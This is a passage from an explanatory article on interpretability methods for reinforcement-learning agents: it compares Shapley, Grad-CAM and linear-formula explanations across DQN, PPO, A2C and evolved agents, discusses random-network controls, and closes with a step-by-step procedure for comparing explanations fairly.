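The researchers also trained a classifier to identify, from a single frame of play, which algorithm had produced it. Its average score in 13 games ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They set aside 20% of the frames for testing rather than whole training runs, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual agents. Training it on two runs of each algorithm and testing it on the third would show whether algorithms have a recognisable style.

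In the submarine game Seaquest, two evolutionary algorithms and the gradient-based A2C tended to settle on the same weak strategy, while Ape-X, which is also gradient-based, visited different parts of the game. Whether an agent had evolved or learned by gradients therefore did not reliably predict how it behaved. Such and colleagues compared the agents using the game's memory, which has the same meaning for every agent. They could not compare hidden layers in the same way because each run learns its own representation.

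When Such and colleagues added noise to the screen, agents that learn a policy directly, including the evolved ones, lost a smaller share of their score than agents that learn action values. This result is harder to interpret because the agents that learn action values had higher scores to begin with. The researchers planned to repeat the test with the copies saved at human level.

### Shapley values for three algorithms in Ms. Pacman

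*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) compares agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. A network condenses each screen into 16 numbers, and the method calculates their Shapley values in states from 1,000 games per agent. It then sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions, picks one state on the border between each pair of groups, and records the agent's move there. Ms. Pacman has nine actions, which gives 36 border states. Qian and Zhao fit decision trees and two kinds of regression to those few examples.

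Feature 12 had the most influence for PPO, features 13 and 14 for DQN, and feature 11 for A2C. The 16 features come from an encoder inside each agent's network, so feature 12 in one agent need not represent the same thing as feature 12 in another. The different rankings therefore do not show that the algorithms rely on different information. Swapping two of an agent's encoder units along with their connections would change its ranking but not its moves.

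ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, applies the same kind of analysis but fits its trees to every recorded state instead of 36. Its PPO tree for Ms. Pacman starts with feature 13, whereas Qian and Zhao's starts with feature 12. The game and the algorithm are the same, so the difference is not evidence about PPO.

The A2C agents also differ between the two studies. In ReShap, the A2C agent chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pacman, so its tree is a single leaf and its Shapley values are negligible. Qian and Zhao's A2C agent had a clear top feature. The difference could come from separate training runs, or from whether each agent samples its moves or always takes the most likely one.

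Qian and colleagues' results for the game LunarLander are easier to compare because its eight features have fixed meanings, such as height, speed and angle. Vertical speed had the most influence for all three algorithms, followed by height for PPO and DQN and by horizontal position for A2C. The shared result for vertical speed is fairly convincing because it appeared even though each agent was explained on its own games. The difference in second place could come from those games or from the agents' unequal strength.

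Both studies held the game, the software library and the explanation method fixed, but not the evaluation states or playing strength. They present one set of Shapley values per algorithm and game and do not report how much the values vary between seeds, so readers cannot tell whether two PPO agents would differ less from each other than a PPO agent and a DQN agent would.

### Attention in five kinds of agent

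In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) followed five agents through training on the platform game CoinRun: DQN, PPO, ICM, RND, and a combination of RND with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. ICM and RND earned extra reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict well. Each agent trained for a million steps on ten levels.

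"Attention" here means the area that a saliency method highlights. Pandev used Grad-CAM, which combines the activity of a network's image filters with gradients to produce a coarse map, and measured how much of the screen the map covered:

| Agent | Coverage |
|---|---|
| ICM | 37.6% |
| Transformer with RND | 35.2% |
| RND | 33.0% |
| PPO | 31.5% |
| DQN | 28.1% |

Pandev concludes that curiosity broadens attention. The order of the agents fits that conclusion, but DQN had consistently low rewards, so its narrow coverage may reflect poor learning. The transformer agent also uses a different network from the others, so the effects of curiosity and network design are hard to separate. The table gives one figure per agent and does not report the spread between seeds, so a gap of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

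The study's evidence about internal representations is even weaker. Pandev trained a separate network to compress the frames each agent had seen, then measured how neatly the compressed frames clustered. Those measurements describe the screens an agent visited, not how the agent's own network represents them.

### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can also disagree about the same agent. In LunarLander, Shapley values rank vertical speed as the DQN agent's most important input. Qian and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to each agent's actions, in which vertical speed has a weight of only −0.03 for DQN, compared with −2.69 for PPO and −3.29 for A2C. A reader of the formulas would conclude that the DQN agent barely uses vertical speed.

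The formula is the less reliable of the two. It treats the action numbers as quantities, although they are arbitrary labels (2 for firing the main engine, 3 for firing the right engine). The DQN formula performed disastrously when it played the game in place of the network.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described either resolving disagreements by an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them. Avoiding particular pairs of methods would not be enough, because *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair that disagreed strongly on every task and measure.

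Some disagreements between methods such as gradients and occlusion are harmless because the methods measure different things. To compare agents, a researcher can apply both methods to every agent and see which differences between agents appear with both. These differences still need testing, because two methods that use only training games can miss the same shortcut. The researcher can test them by altering the feature in question and counting how many moves change.

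### Random networks as controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks can produce false findings, and proposes networks with random weights as a control. In one experiment, probes used the activity of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. The experiments involve language models, but researchers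 can apply the same control to game-playing agents.

The test applies one method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely produce such a strong result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

If e ranks last in a trained paddle network, that alone is weak evidence that training taught the network to ignore the opponent. Among random networks that are weighted sums of b, p and e, with weights from the same distribution, e ranks last in a third. Counting the moves that change when e changes is not enough either. If the weights are as likely to be positive as negative and there is no constant, a quarter of the random networks have three weights of the same sign and never change their move, whatever happens to e. A better score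 is the effect of altering b minus the effect of altering e, which is 33 percentage points for the reference rule.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring attribution methods differently, by how well the credit they give each feature matches the measured effect of altering it. This score would be misleading as a test of whether training produced a pattern. Random networks also compute something, and an accurate attribution method should describe them accurately too, so the trained network might score no higher than the random ones even though its explanation is correct.

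Random networks can show whether a pattern depends on training, but testing whether it depends on the algorithm requires several agents trained with each one.

### A procedure for four kinds of agent

Someone could compare a rule agent, a decision tree, an evolved network and a deep policy in the paddle game as follows:

1. Describe every state by b, p and e, and explain the chosen move, coded as 1 for up and 0 for down. This rules out differences caused by the names of features or the scale of outputs. If the deep policy sees pixels, change the heights in the game's memory and redraw the screen.
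2. Train at least five trees, five evolved networks and five deep policies with different seeds, and save copies throughout training. Compare copies with similar scores against the same opponent. This makes it unlikely that a difference comes from one unusual run or from unequal strength. The rule agent needs only one copy.
3. Collect an equal number of states from each kind of agent, and add games in which the opponent moves at random. Use this pool for every agent. This rules out the change in ranking from the opening example, and the added games make it possible to tell b from e.
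4. Measure how often each pair of agents chooses the same move, and check that no agent always chooses the same one. This identifies differences in explanation that simply reflect different play, and rules out high agreement between agents that have learned nothing.
5. Calculate Shapley values with one background distribution and independent filling, using the same software for every agent. The rule agent's credit for e must be zero. If it is, this rules out one basic fault in the software. Repeating the calculation with new random samples shows how much of a difference is sampling error.
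6. Alter b, p and e separately in every agent and count the changed moves. This rules out explanations that do not match behaviour. In the tree and the evolved network, also check the results against the tests and weights. If the method fails there, it has no claim to be trusted on the deep policy.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on at least 20 random networks with the same wiring as each trained network. For the tree, fit new trees to the same states with the actions shuffled. This rules out patterns that appear without any learning.
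8. For each pair of learned kinds, compare the difference between their averages with the differences in all possible regroupings of the runs. If few regroupings give a difference as large, seed variation is an unlikely explanation. With several features and several pairs of agents, correct for the number of comparisons, or some will look significant by chance, as they did in the salmon.
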